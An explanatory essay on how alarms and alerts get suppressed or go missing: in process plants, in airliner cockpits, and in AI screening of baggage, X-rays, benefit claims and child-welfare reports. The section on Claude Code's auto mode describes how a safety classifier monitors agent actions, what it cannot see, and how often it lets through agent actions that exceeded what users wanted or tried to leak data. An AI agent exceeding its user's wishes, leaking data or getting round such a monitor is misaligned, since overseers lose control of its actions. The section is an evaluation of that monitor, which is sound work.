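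A problem can go unreported at any of these steps. At BP-Husky, one of the drum's two level instruments measured the pressure of the liquid, and technicians had calibrated it for a liquid about as dense as water. Naphtha is only about two-thirds as dense, so the reading stuck at about 67% however much naphtha was in the drum, and the instrument never triggered its alarm for a dangerously high level. Nobody had suppressed that alarm, so a list of suppressed alarms would not have revealed the fault.

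Choosing an alarm limit involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as any other threshold, but timing also matters. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* advises setting alarm levels so that operators can finish their response before conditions get worse. Alarm delays should also leave enough time for that response. The level in the BP-Husky drum rose from 10% to 85% in about five minutes, so a five-second delay would have used up little of the warning time, while a delay of several minutes would have used up most of it.

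Deadbands and delays can greatly reduce repeated alarms. In the 75 minutes before the BP-Husky fire, the console received 765 alarms from 203 alarm points, and six points produced almost half of them. The CSB concluded that fuller use of deadbands and delays would have made the alarm flood more manageable, and that the operators could then have stopped the naphtha.

That may be optimistic. If each of the 203 points had sounded only once, the operators would still have received about 27 alarms every ten minutes, down from an average of 102. Guidance from EEMUA, an association of plant owners, describes more than 100 alarms in ten minutes after an upset as "definitely excessive" and 20 to 100 as "hard to cope with". Removing every repeat would have moved the console from the first range to near the bottom of the second. To get down to ten, the refinery would also have had to prevent some alarms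 from appearing at all.

### Shelving, designed suppression and out of service

ISA published ISA-18.2 in 2009 and updated it in 2016. Its committee has since begun a third revision. The standard recognises three kinds of suppression, which differ in who decides to hide the alarm and for how long.

Shelving lets an operator who already knows about a problem hide its alarm until a timer brings it back. The BP-Husky operator shelved the two tower alarms.

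In designed suppression, the control system automatically suppresses alarms when the plant enters a certain state, following a rule that engineers wrote in advance. ISA's *Applying Alarm Management* gives start-up and shutdown as examples of planned states, and a compressor trip, an unexpected shutdown of the machine, as an unplanned one. A trip can make dozens of readings abnormal at once, and most of the resulting alarms require no extra action from the operator. Aircraft use a similar method to withhold some cockpit warnings during take-off.

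Taking an alarm out of service is appropriate during maintenance, such as when a technician is replacing a pressure sensor and its readings are meaningless. The main risk is that nobody returns the alarm to service when the work is finished.

Disabling an alarm is different from suppressing it. The OPC Foundation's *Alarms*, part of a specification for exchanging data between industrial systems, explains that alarms in any of the three suppressed states remain fully functional, while the system does not process a disabled alarm at all. If a suppressed alarm still becomes active in the background, investigators can find out after an accident when the operator would have heard it.

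Products define suppression differently. According to *Alarm shelving and suppression*, a manual for the commercial control system WinCC OA, a shelved alert stays active in the background, but suppression by design prevents the system from generating the alert. Engineers checking what their rules have hidden may then have to reconstruct the missing alerts from stored sensor readings.

### A suppression rule for a stopped pump

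When an operator stops the cooling-water pump, the pressure at its outlet falls below 5 bar. That is normal and needs no response, so an engineer might write this rule:

show the alarm if the pressure is low **and** the pump is running.

To apply the rule, the control system needs a signal that shows whether the pump is running. Suppose the signal comes from an electrical contact in the motor's switchgear, and the contact can stick.

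| Actual condition of the pump | Signal | Low-pressure alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped on purpose | Stopped | Hidden | One fewer needless alarm |
| Running with a blocked inlet | Running | Shown | The operator can respond |
| Stopped on purpose | Running | Shown | A needless alarm |
| Running with a blocked inlet | Stopped | Hidden | The operator misses the fault |
| Stopped by an electrical fault | Stopped | Hidden | The operator misses the fault unless another alarm reports it |

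In the fourth row, the sensor correctly measures the low pressure and the system correctly compares it with the limit, but the stuck contact keeps the alarm off the screen. The operator may learn of the problem only when the equipment that needs the cooling water overheats. By then there is less time to act, and the high-temperature alarm does not show that the cause is the pump.

Staff are more likely to notice the rule's harmless errors than its dangerous ones. If a contact sticks on "running", it causes a needless alarm every time someone stops the pump, so staff will probably report it. If it sticks on "stopped", the rule suppresses every alarm, and the contact could stay broken until the pump fails.

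A rule can hide a fault even when the signal is right, as in the fifth row, where the pump has stopped but nobody meant it to. The engineer's reasoning applied only to deliberate stops, but the rule covers unintended ones too.

One solution is to hide the alarm only if the motor is drawing no current and an operator has ordered it to stop. The system would then show the alarm in both dangerous cases, because the blocked pump is still drawing current and nobody ordered the failed one to stop. This works only if the two signals are independent, because if both pass through the same faulty electronics, they can be wrong together.

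Another solution is to change the limit instead of hiding the alarm. If the pressure normally settles at 2 bar when the pump is off, the system could lower the limit to 1 bar in that state, and a leaking pipe would still trigger the alarm.

The signals that suppression rules rely on are sometimes wrong. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, so any suppression rule that depended on that valve's position would have acted on false information. The danger grows with the number of alarms a rule hides. If a plant hides 40 alarms whenever a compressor stops, one wrong signal can hide all 40 while the compressor is running.

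### Whether fewer alarms lead to better detection

*Alarm Processing Methods*, a 2003 review for nuclear plants by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), found that fairly simple techniques could substantially reduce the number of alarms during an upset. Its researchers applied time delays, the removal of redundant alarms and event-based suppression to alarm records from three plant simulators. They also examined alarm histories from real reactor shutdowns. Hundreds of alarms could arrive within minutes, and operators typically had to ignore them in the early stages.

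Operators consistently preferred the methods that removed the most alarms, as long as no information was completely taken away. That condition is reasonable, and it resembles the naval display that dimmed less threatening aircraft without deleting them. But neither a lower alarm count nor a favourable opinion shows that operators detect more faults. Participants in several experiments on automated aids misjudged how the aid had affected them, and control-room staff could make the same mistake about alarms they never saw.

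EPRI suggested an approach that hides no alarms. Many of the same alarms occur every time a reactor shuts down, so a plant can compare past shutdowns, list the expected alarms and highlight any others. For one site, the researchers compared three shutdowns and listed the alarms that occurred in at least two of them. The review also covers expected alarms that fail to appear. If a backup pump always produces an alarm on starting and this time doesn't, the pump may not have started. A system that hid all expected alarms would remove that clue.

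Suppression can still be worthwhile even if it sometimes hides a crucial alarm, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 100 alarms arrive in ten minutes, one of them is crucial, and the operator can read only ten. An operator who picked at random would read the crucial alarm 10% of the time. Now suppose a filter hides 80 of the alarms, including the crucial one 20% of the time. The operator can read half of the remaining 20, so the chance of reading the crucial alarm rises to 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

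On a quiet day with five alarms, an operator without the filter would read all of them. A filter that hid the crucial alarm one time in five would lower detection from 100% to 80%. Because the filter helps in a flood but does harm at other times, there is good reason to switch it on only when a flood begins. Its benefit in a flood would be smaller in a real control room, where operators use colours and priorities to choose what to read.

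A fair comparison of crews with and without a filter would have to include faults whose alarms the filter hides. Otherwise the test would measure the benefit of a shorter list but not how often the filter causes crews to miss a fault.

AI could replace hand-written rules with patterns learned from past alarms, and the choice of training data would then matter. An obvious method is to hide the kinds of alarm that operators have ignored before. At BP-Husky, operators ignored the high-flow alarm that pointed to the source of the naphtha. A filter trained on their responses that evening would learn to hide one of the most useful alarms.

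A filter can also be trained to hide alarms that usually follow other alarms. Because serious accidents are rare, its training records consist mostly of upsets that ended safely, and an alarm that was redundant in all of those could be essential in the next one. Engineers can read the pump rule and notice that it covers unplanned stops, but they may not be able to inspect a learned filter in the same way, so it is more important to test it on recorded upsets. BP's Toledo refinery had a suitable one from 2019, when naphtha overfilled the same drum by the same route. If a proposed filter would have hidden the alarms that revealed the 2019 overfill, engineers should reject it or use it only to highlight alarms.

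### Safeguards against hiding the wrong alarm

HSE advises that every alarm should be useful to the operator and have a defined response. A plant can apply this by recording what might cause each alarm, what the operator should do, how much time there is and what happens if nobody acts. Alarms that require no action can be moved to a log, which reduces alarm floods without suppression. ISA's *Basic Alarm Design* (2024) leaves most designed suppression to separate guidance on methods that need additional logic, programming or modelling. Basic measures such as deadbands and delays are simpler to start with.

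The written justification should also cover the suppression rule. For the cooling-water pump, the engineer would have to write that low pressure needs no response when the pump is stopped. A colleague might then point out that this is a standby pump, which should start automatically if the main one fails, so low pressure while it is stopped could be the most important fault the alarm can indicate.

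Time limits prevent operators from shelving an alarm and forgetting it. At BP-Husky, operators could shelve an alarm for at most 12 hours, with shorter limits for some alarms and no shelving for others. Naphtha reached the drum three minutes after the operator shelved the tower's alarms, and the vapour ignited 37 minutes after that, so even a one-hour limit would have been too long.

For a fast-moving hazard, bringing the alarm back when the situation gets worse, such as when the level passes a second, higher limit, would be safer. A plant could also prevent operators from shelving every alarm for the same danger. The tower had two independent level instruments so that one failure would not remove all warning. When the operator shelved both alarms, neither appeared on the active alarm list, even though both instruments were still reporting.

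A list of suppressed alarms helps operators judge whether the absence of an alarm means that conditions are normal. Without it, someone starting a shift might assume a tower is fine because its high-level alarm is silent, when a colleague has shelved that alarm. The list is useful only if people read it, and they are unlikely to have time during an alarm flood. A plant could instead mark the tower's symbol on the main display, so that operators see that the alarm is suppressed when they check the tower.

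Such a list might not include alarms that someone has disabled by mistake. The BP-Husky gas detector worked, and people outside could hear its horn. Its readings would also have been available in the control room, but its alarm there neither sounded nor appeared on the screen. An error in the software that manages alarm settings kept disabling the alarm. Comparing the alarm's setting with the one stored in that software might not have revealed the problem, because the stored setting could itself have been wrong. A more reliable check is to release test gas at the detector and see whether the alarm sounds in the control room.

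Plants also need to review changes to equipment, because these can alter what an alarm means even if nobody changes its settings. During maintenance in 2022, the refinery changed how an instrument measured the water level in another drum. Water had previously overflowed into the naphtha outlet at a reading of 100%, but after the change it overflowed at 69%, and the operators did not know this. An alarm set at 80% would no longer have sounded before the water overflowed.

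Counting alarms will not reveal most of these problems. A plant that tracks only alarm floods can improve its figures by suppressing more alarms, whether those alarms are redundant or essential. If the system keeps a record of the alarms it hides, engineers can compare that record after each upset with what went wrong.

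## Warnings withheld or missing in the cockpit

An airliner withholds alerts on every flight, whereas a suppression rule in a control room may go unused for days. Pilots can't stop halfway through a take-off to read a list of faults, so designers decide in advance which faults justify an interruption. An alert may also be missing because it failed, because its logic rejected a sensor reading, or because the manufacturer delivered the aircraft with an alert that doesn't work.

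### Ranking alerts and holding them back

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ranks alerts by urgency in *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), its guidance for manufacturers. A warning is for a condition that pilots must know about and act on immediately. A caution also requires immediate awareness, but the response can come later. An advisory requires neither immediate awareness nor an immediate response. Warnings are red and cautions amber or yellow, and both must reach the pilots through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing. If several alerts arise together, the most urgent comes first and may interrupt the sound of a less urgent one.

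Inhibition goes further than ranking. It is a form of alarm suppression, although the FAA uses "suppressing" only for alerts already on display. The guidance recommends inhibiting alerts when they are unnecessary, when one higher-level alert can replace several, or when distracting the crew could itself cause a hazard.

Take-off is the clearest example of such a hazard. Pilots who want to stop must start braking before a speed known as V1, or they may run out of runway. The aircraft's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so stopping from 140 knots means losing four times as much energy as stopping from 70, with less runway left. A pilot who brakes hard at high speed for a minor fault could run off the end of the runway in an aircraft that would have flown safely.

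AviationHunt's *21 Air Conditioning* lists when an Airbus withholds alerts about its air-conditioning packs, the units that supply cooled air to the cabin. The table shows how two entries from that list apply to the ten flight phases that the A320's warning computers use.

| Flight phase | Pack overheating | Pack switched off, no fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Power on, engines not started | Shown | Withheld |
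| 2. First engine start to take-off power | Shown | Withheld |
| 3. Take-off power to 80 knots | Withheld | Withheld |
| 4. 80 knots to lift-off | Withheld | Withheld |
| 5. Lift-off to 1,500 feet | Withheld | Withheld |
| 6. Climb, cruise and descent to 800 feet | Shown | Shown |
| 7. 800 feet to touchdown | Withheld | Withheld |
| 8. Touchdown to 80 knots | Withheld | Withheld |
| 9. 80 knots to engine shutdown | Shown | Withheld |
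| 10. After engine shutdown | Shown | Withheld |

If a pack overheats during the take-off run and is still too hot at 1,500 feet, the caution appears then. The inhibition has delayed the alert by a minute or two, during which the crew could have done little about the pack. According to AviationHunt, the aircraft displays a magenta "T.O. INHIBIT" message throughout this period. The message shows pilots that some alerts are inhibited, but not whether any alert is currently being withheld.

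Other alerts are most useful at the start of take-off. In *The Take Off Securing Function* (2009), Airbus describes a check that compares three values for the aircraft's pitch trim, which affects how readily the nose rises. If one differs from the other two by more than 1.3 degrees, a caution appears. The check runs when pilots press a test button and again in phase 3, while the aircraft is still slow enough to stop easily.

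### Take-off warnings that failed without notice

On 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255, an MD-82, took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. These surfaces extend from the back and front of the wings to provide enough lift at low speed. The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings lost much of their lift, and hit a light pole just beyond the runway. The crash killed 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground.

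The MD-82 had a warning for this mistake. When the pilots moved the throttles forward, a horn should have sounded, followed by a synthetic voice naming the flaps and slats, but neither did. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) that the power supply for this take-off warning had received no electricity. The captain's stall warning shared that supply, and it also appeared to have had no power. The spoken stall warning normally came from two speakers slightly out of step, which produced an echo, but the cockpit recording had no echo. The captain's stall-warning bulbs also showed none of the damage typical of bulbs that are lit on impact.

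The electricity should have come through a single circuit breaker. The crash damaged it too badly to show whether someone had opened it, whether it had tripped, or whether it had stopped conducting while appearing closed.

A "fail" light could have revealed the problem, but its designers had intended it to help mechanics find faults inside the warning unit. The unit's logic did not treat a loss of output power as a fault if there was no input power. When investigators opened the same breaker on a similar aircraft, the light stayed off. The manufacturer's safety analysis had wrongly stated that it would come on. An FAA engineer testified that the agency would have approved the design even without this error, because pilots had other ways to check the flaps.

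The pilots had other ways to check the flaps and slats. The flap handle was in the retracted position, an indicator showed the flaps were up, and the first item on the taxi checklist, which they never carried out, required both pilots to verify the setting. Once the take-off began, they were unlikely to notice the indicator, which was outside or at the edge of the area they normally watched. Two other cues were lights that had failed to come on, one for the slats and one for a system that provides extra thrust if an engine fails.

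The pilots did notice one consequence of missing the checklist. The automatic throttle would not engage at first because they had not selected a setting on that checklist. They corrected this before reaching 100 knots and continued the take-off.

The NTSB linked the missed checklist to interruptions, a late change of runway and the crew's loose checklist habits, so it is unclear whether the pilots relied on the warning. The warning's failure may have removed a last chance to correct their mistake without making the mistake more likely.

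Twenty-one years later, another MD-82 crashed in much the same way. Spanair flight 5022 took off from Madrid on 20 August 2008 with its flaps and slats retracted, and 154 of the 172 people on board died. Spain's accident investigation commission, CIAIAC, identified four missed opportunities to prevent the crash in its report, *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP*. The crew did not select the flaps, did not cross-check the lever and lights after starting the engines, left the flaps out of the taxi checks, and did not verify the position shown on the instruments during the final visual check.

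This crew had also been interrupted. They had abandoned an earlier departure because a probe that measures outside air temperature was reading up to 104°C. They returned to have the problem fixed and taxied out again after an hour's delay, according to Lacagnina's (2012) summary of the investigation.

The probe's high temperature readings may have been a clue to the missing warning. A single relay, R2-5, controlled both the probe's heater, which should run only in flight, and the take-off warning, which should work only on the ground. If the relay wrongly indicated that the aircraft was flying, the heater would run on the ground and the take-off warning would be off. The flight recorder had registered six abnormally high temperatures in three days, but crews had entered only three in the technical log. A mechanic disconnected the heater, which removed the symptom but would not have repaired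 the relay. CIAIAC could not reliably establish why the warning failed, so this explanation remains unproven.

A similar failure had occurred on Lanzarote in 2007, when an MD-83 with 140 passengers took off without flaps but returned safely. The crew had not tested the warning before starting the engines. According to CIAIAC, they had also missed an open circuit breaker for the relays that detect whether the aircraft is on the ground. Several other systems were showing faults, and the co-pilot tried to reset them.

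All three crews could have seen that the flaps were retracted, so their errors resemble those of people using an advisory aid. But they had no easy way to tell that the take-off warning had stopped working. Two weeks after the Detroit crash, the manufacturer recommended testing the warning before every flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made such a test mandatory only after the Spanair crash. The NTSB pointed out that the warning can still fail between the test and take-off.

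The NTSB argued in its *Safety Recommendation* (1988) that the fail light should also detect a loss of incoming power. The FAA estimated that a cockpit light would cost about $1,050 per aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA Seeks Takeoff Alarm Lights for Commercial Jets*. But a light that detects only lost power would not reveal a stuck relay. Detecting that would take a second, independent signal, as with the stuck contact on the cooling-water pump.

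### Whether alerting systems reduce pilots' monitoring

In a 2001 study by Scott Galster and Raja Parasuraman, instrument-rated general aviation pilots detected fewer engine faults when they used an engine-indicating and crew-alerting system than when they monitored the engines themselves.

This finding agrees with the simulator studies of omission errors, and it involved a type of system that airliners use. But it is only weak evidence of how often airline crews miss faults, because those crews are trained differently and work in pairs. The pilots were also monitoring engines continuously, whereas a flap setting needs checking only at certain points before take-off. Reliance on an alert could affect the two tasks differently.

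### A stall warning that stopped during a stall

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. It fell into the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

The stall warning depended on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls when this angle becomes too large. According to the final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the aircraft treated its angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all its measured airspeeds were below 60 knots. This was normally a reasonable precaution, because the vanes that measure the angle need enough airflow to align themselves, and an airliner should never fly that slowly. But the stall became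 so deep that the measured airspeeds fell below the limit, and the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled.

The warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds by then, and neither pilot had mentioned it, so its later silence cannot explain their earlier failure to respond. The silence may have mattered more to the captain, who returned from his rest break only seconds before the warning stopped. He had less than three minutes to work out what was happening, and the most direct evidence of a stall had just disappeared.

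The silence also gave the pilots misleading feedback. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it could raise the airspeed readings enough to make them valid and set off the warning again, while raising the nose could stop the warning. A pilot who judged each action by whether the warning sounded would have learned to raise the nose instead of lowering it.

The crew still had other cues that together indicated a stall. The altimeters showed the aircraft losing height at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up and its engines at high power, and the airframe was shaking. Part of the omission was therefore a failure to interpret visible evidence. But the cockpit did not display the angle of attack, which was the most useful measurement, and the crew had good reason to doubt their airspeed readings after the earlier failure. The BEA recommended reviewing how stall warnings work at very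 low measured speeds and whether pilots should have a direct display of the angle of attack.

### An alert that most 737 MAX aircraft lacked

The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, and an "AOA DISAGREE" alert should appear if their readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing intended the alert to be standard, but the display software activated it only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About 80% of the fleet therefore lacked a working alert. Boeing acknowledged in 2019 that its engineers had discovered the problem in 2017. The company had decided that the alert was not necessary for safety and that the fix could wait for a planned software update.

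The aircraft on Lion Air flight 610 had no working alert for disagreement between its left and right angle-of-attack sensors. On 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right. Flight-control software called MCAS, which used only the left sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The pilots had signs of trouble. The captain's control column shook from lift-off to warn of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different airspeeds and altitudes. But the pilots could not see either angle-of-attack reading, so checking their displays more carefully would not have directly revealed that the two readings disagreed. The crew manuals also did not describe MCAS.

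The alert might not have saved them even if it had appeared. Its checklist listed only possible airspeed and altitude errors, and gave no instructions for stopping MCAS. The alert was also missing on the aircraft's previous flight, which had the same sensor fault. That crew landed safely after switching off the motor that MCAS was using. They reported the airspeed and altitude problems but had no alert to report. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found in its final report that the missing alert deprived mechanics of information that could have helped them identify the faulty sensor. Maintenance was probably the better opportunity to prevent the accident, because the mechanics had time to investigate on the ground.

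### Certification rules for inhibition and failure

The main US rule on crew alerts is section 25.1322 of the federal aviation regulations. The FAA rewrote it in 2010 because the old version prescribed coloured lights and was out of date for aircraft with integrated displays and sounds. EASA adopted matching requirements in 2011.

The rule requires manufacturers to prevent alerts that are inappropriate or unnecessary in a particular phase of flight. This could encourage them to inhibit too much, so the FAA's guidance also asks them to document analyses and tests showing that delayed or inhibited alerts do not harm safety. If pilots inhibit an alert themselves, the cockpit must clearly indicate this for as long as the inhibition lasts. Manufacturers also cannot make pulling a circuit breaker the main way to silence a false alert. A pulled breaker can disable several warnings at once and leave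 little sign of it, and is one possible explanation for the Northwest accident.

Under the guidance, manufacturers must assess the loss of an alert together with the condition it is meant to detect, and consider whether a single failure could cause both. For a take-off warning, the analysis has to include the flight on which the pilots forget to set the flaps and the warning has failed, so a manufacturer can't treat the warning as non-essential just because pilots normally set the flaps correctly. Under the same guidance, losing one of several redundant sensors may not require an alert, but losing the only sensor that a system uses should.

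In a joint policy, EASA and the authorities of the United States, Canada and Brazil say they had interpreted section 25.1322 in significantly different ways. They agreed that failure flags on a pilot's main flight display count as alerts and must meet the section's requirements. But some approved aircraft do not follow this interpretation, and a manufacturer that changes only the logic of an existing flag, including the conditions that inhibit it, does not have to redesign the flag.

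In the same policy, the authorities decided that pilots must know immediately if they lose guidance during an instrument approach, but that the rules do not require a red warning, because the right response depends on altitude, weather and the type of failure. A warning could also distract pilots who can already see the runway.

In December 2022, Congress exempted two new versions of the 737 MAX from a deadline for modern alerting systems. It also required the MAX to have an additional, calculated source of angle-of-attack information and a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines must add both to existing MAX aircraft within three years of the MAX 10's certification.

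In 2024 the FAA also revised its general rule on system safety to cover latent failures, which neither pilots nor mechanics notice when they happen. If such a failure could combine with another to cause a serious accident, manufacturers must eliminate it where practical or limit how long it can stay hidden. The failed take-off warning at Detroit fits this description, but the rule mainly governs new designs and does not automatically require changes to aircraft already in service.

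## How AI screening decides which cases a person sees

AI screening can hide a whole case, such as a suitcase, an X-ray or a benefit claim, whereas alarm suppression hides messages about equipment, which people can often check in some other way. The screening threshold is the best-known reason a case goes unseen, but a case can drop out at any of seven steps, and different people usually control different steps.

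| Step | How a case can drop out | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Entry | The case never goes to the model | Managers or the developer |
| 2. Data | The model lacks the information that would reveal the problem | The developer and whoever keeps the records |
| 3. Scoring | The model predicts something other than the problem itself | The developer and the client |
| 4. Threshold | The score is too low | The supplier or a manager |
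| 5. Queue order | Other cases come first | Managers |
| 6. Staff time | Staff run out of time before they reach the case | Whoever sets the budget |
| 7. Disposal | The system closes the case instead of holding it | Managers and regulators |

### What the model receives

Anthropic's Claude Code is an AI agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. It originally asked the user to approve each command or file edit. In auto mode, which became the default for many subscribers in August 2026, a second model called a classifier checks actions and blocks those it rates as dangerous. But according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without this check, partly because the user can review the edits later.

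Anthropic also gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. This prevents the agent's explanations, or hostile text on a web page, from causing the classifier to approve an action. But if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

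The data available to a model can matter more than its accuracy. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* shows this in a simulation of US food-benefit payments, which assumes that AI can detect only errors visible in the case file. The AI could detect that a caseworker had typed the wrong figure from a payslip, but not that an applicant had an unreported second job. In the main version, the AI flags 80% of the visible errors, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check. Of every 100 visible errors, 20 therefore go unflagged and another 16 remain after review.

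States will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if wrong payments reach 6% of the total, and 27 jurisdictions in the simulation started at or above that level. Reviewing only the cases the AI flagged brought 19 of the 27 below 6%. Changing which kinds of error the AI could detect had the largest effect on this number. It fell to 14 if the AI could detect only mistakes in policy, data entry and calculation, and rose to all 27 if the AI could also detect what applicants had left out or misreported.

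Bad records can have the same effect as missing ones. When someone reported abuse in Illinois, a program ranked the children involved by their risk of death or serious injury. It gave 4,100 children a 90% risk but did not flag two children under two who later died, Gizmodo reported. The state's child welfare agency ended the program in 2017 because the agency's director considered it unreliable, according to the Associated Press (2017). The supplier, Eckerd Connects, defended its model, saying the agency's data had contained multiple errors. Even if the supplier was right, a caseworker using the rankings could not tell which children the errors had affected.

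At airports, the choice of scanner partly determines what the software can detect. CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), a Swiss survey of ten suppliers of baggage-screening software, found that prohibited items are harder to detect when other objects overlap them or when they lie at an awkward angle. Scanners that take several views or a three-dimensional image reduce this problem. Detection also depends on the software's list of target items. Nearly all the products detect guns and knives, but only some detect hand grenades. An operator who looked at every image might notice a strange object that is not on the list, but one who saw only the software's alarms would not have the chance.

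### What the score means and where the threshold lies

A model can predict only outcomes that someone has recorded, and these may differ from the harm that matters. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes a Pennsylvania model that scores reports of suspected child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The score estimates the chance that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years. An earlier version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, but the developers dropped that prediction because new reports could have causes other than serious abuse. Removal is a better measure, but a case of undiscovered abuse still counts as a good outcome.

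County leaders have set the software to default to "screen out", which means no investigation, when a report scores 12 or less and every child in the household is at least seven. Call screeners still see the report, and supervisors regularly override the default, so the tool is advisory, though its recommendation is strong. It could still work like a filter when staff are tired or busy, since some screeners told researchers they were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with a score.

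In breast screening, researchers sometimes choose a threshold by how much work it will save. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, lists one study that chose its threshold in advance to clear about half of all examinations, and another that set its threshold using images from outside the study. When workload determines the threshold, the number of missed cancers follows from that choice rather than helping to determine it. Oxipit, which sells software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, instead uses a hospital's past X-rays to estimate what share the software can clear with high certainty. The company says this can be 15% to 40% of daily reporting.

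A threshold that worked on past images may not work on new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography software on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), then at 12 sites where it had no effect on patients' care. The images at these sites differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. If the software had already been clearing cases, the first sign of the problem might have been a change in how many it cleared, which staff would have noticed only if they were tracking that number.

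Some systems apply two thresholds in succession. Anthropic's classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reconsiders only the actions it has flagged. In tests, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. But in a test on 52 real dangerous actions, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. A second check of this kind can only remove flags, so unless it is perfect, it will clear some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. To catch dangerous actions that the first stage missed, it would have to check some of the actions that stage allowed.

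### How queue depth becomes a threshold

In the food-benefit simulation, each flag takes a reviewer five minutes to check. Suppose a state has 40 hours of reviewers' time in a week, enough for 480 flags, and the AI raises 800. Of these, 500 concern earnings, 200 housing costs and 100 medical expenses. When the simulated staff use only AI flags, they start with the category that has accounted for the most money in past errors and finish it before moving to the next. If that category is earnings, they would check 480 earnings flags and none of the housing or medical flags.

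If a caseworker ignored a household's medical bills and set its benefit too low, nobody would then open the flag. The payment goes out anyway, so the error is missed, not just caught late. Medical flags go unreviewed because of the queue order and the hours available, not because of a software setting. Changing the order or the hours changes which flags go unreviewed. With 60 hours, reviewers would check every earnings and housing flag and 20 of the medical ones.

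The software's records hide the threshold because they list all 800 cases as flagged. If every flag is equally likely to be right, reviewers with 40 hours would see only 48% of the visible errors, although the AI had flagged 80% of them. A manager could reveal the gap by recording where in the queue staff stopped each day and what kinds of case they didn't reach.

The simulation also tested having reviewers search each file themselves, starting with the households at highest predicted risk of error. With this approach, 25 of the 27 jurisdictions got below 6%. A combined approach, in which reviewers check the AI's flags first and then search unflagged cases in order of risk, got 26 jurisdictions below 6% and typically cost about a seventh as much as risk-based review alone. These cost estimates are optimistic because the simulation uses hindsight to pick the best set of checks for each budget.

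Even under the combined approach, flagged cases got no further search, so a flag on an applicant's housing costs could draw attention away from a mistake in their earnings. This contributed to the failure in the District of Columbia, where review removed 55% of the money paid in error but needed to remove about 57%.

Reordering a queue does less harm when staff eventually review every case in it. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes a service that used AI to speed up evaluation for women with high-risk mammograms, but not to clear the other women.

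### Systems that clear cases without a reader

Airports have long used "alarm-only viewing" for hold baggage, where an operator sees an image only if the machine raises an alarm, according to Passenger Terminal Today. The practice is now spreading to cabin bags. World Border Security Congress' *Smiths Detection Secures ECAC Certification for AI‑Driven Cabin Baggage Screening* reports that one manufacturer's software has European approval for this use.

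Scotland has used a similar arrangement to screen people with diabetes for eye disease. *Artificial Intelligence and Corneal Confocal Microscopy* reports that software replaced the first human grader and sent images with suspected disease on to a person, which cut manual grading by more than 35%. Fleming, Mellor and colleagues (2024) explain in *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme* that the software could clear only images good enough to grade. The rest also went to a person, so a blurred photograph was not passed as healthy.

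Researchers can measure a filter's misses by running it on cases that people also read. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (2026), Storey, Chung and colleagues did this for a year at five NHS sites, without using the AI's results in patients' care. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a comparison of Oxipit's ChestLink software with clinicians' reports. For mammograms, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* calculated what would have happened in Norway if AI had cleared the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores. The table compares these tests with figures from baggage software makers and Anthropic.

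| Cases that no person would review | Misses |
|---|---|
| 12,422 of 63,083 chest X-rays at the NHS sites | 31 clinically significant findings, or one in 400 cleared X-rays |
| 9,821 chest X-rays in the ChestLink test | 15 clinically significant findings, or about one in 650 |
| About 712,000 mammograms in Norway | 732 cancers, or about one in 970 |
| Cabin bags without an alarm | Less than 20% of almost every type of prohibited item, and often less than 10%, by suppliers' own figures |
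| Agent actions that the classifier allows | 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |

The miss rates from Storey and colleagues and the ChestLink test can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. Storey and colleagues give an NHS rate of 0.05% for clinically significant misses, as a share of all X-rays. The ChestLink rate is 0.15%, as a share of cleared X-rays. The NHS rate is 0.25% when calculated that way. The two studies may also have used different standards for what was clinically significant.

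The Norwegian filter would have cleared 9.4% of known cancers, even though only 0.1% of the mammograms it cleared contained one. A supplier could truthfully advertise either number. The baggage and agent figures are shares of problems missed, so they can't be compared directly with the X-ray figures. CASRA also warns that the baggage suppliers' rates can't be compared with one another, because the suppliers tested their products on different items.

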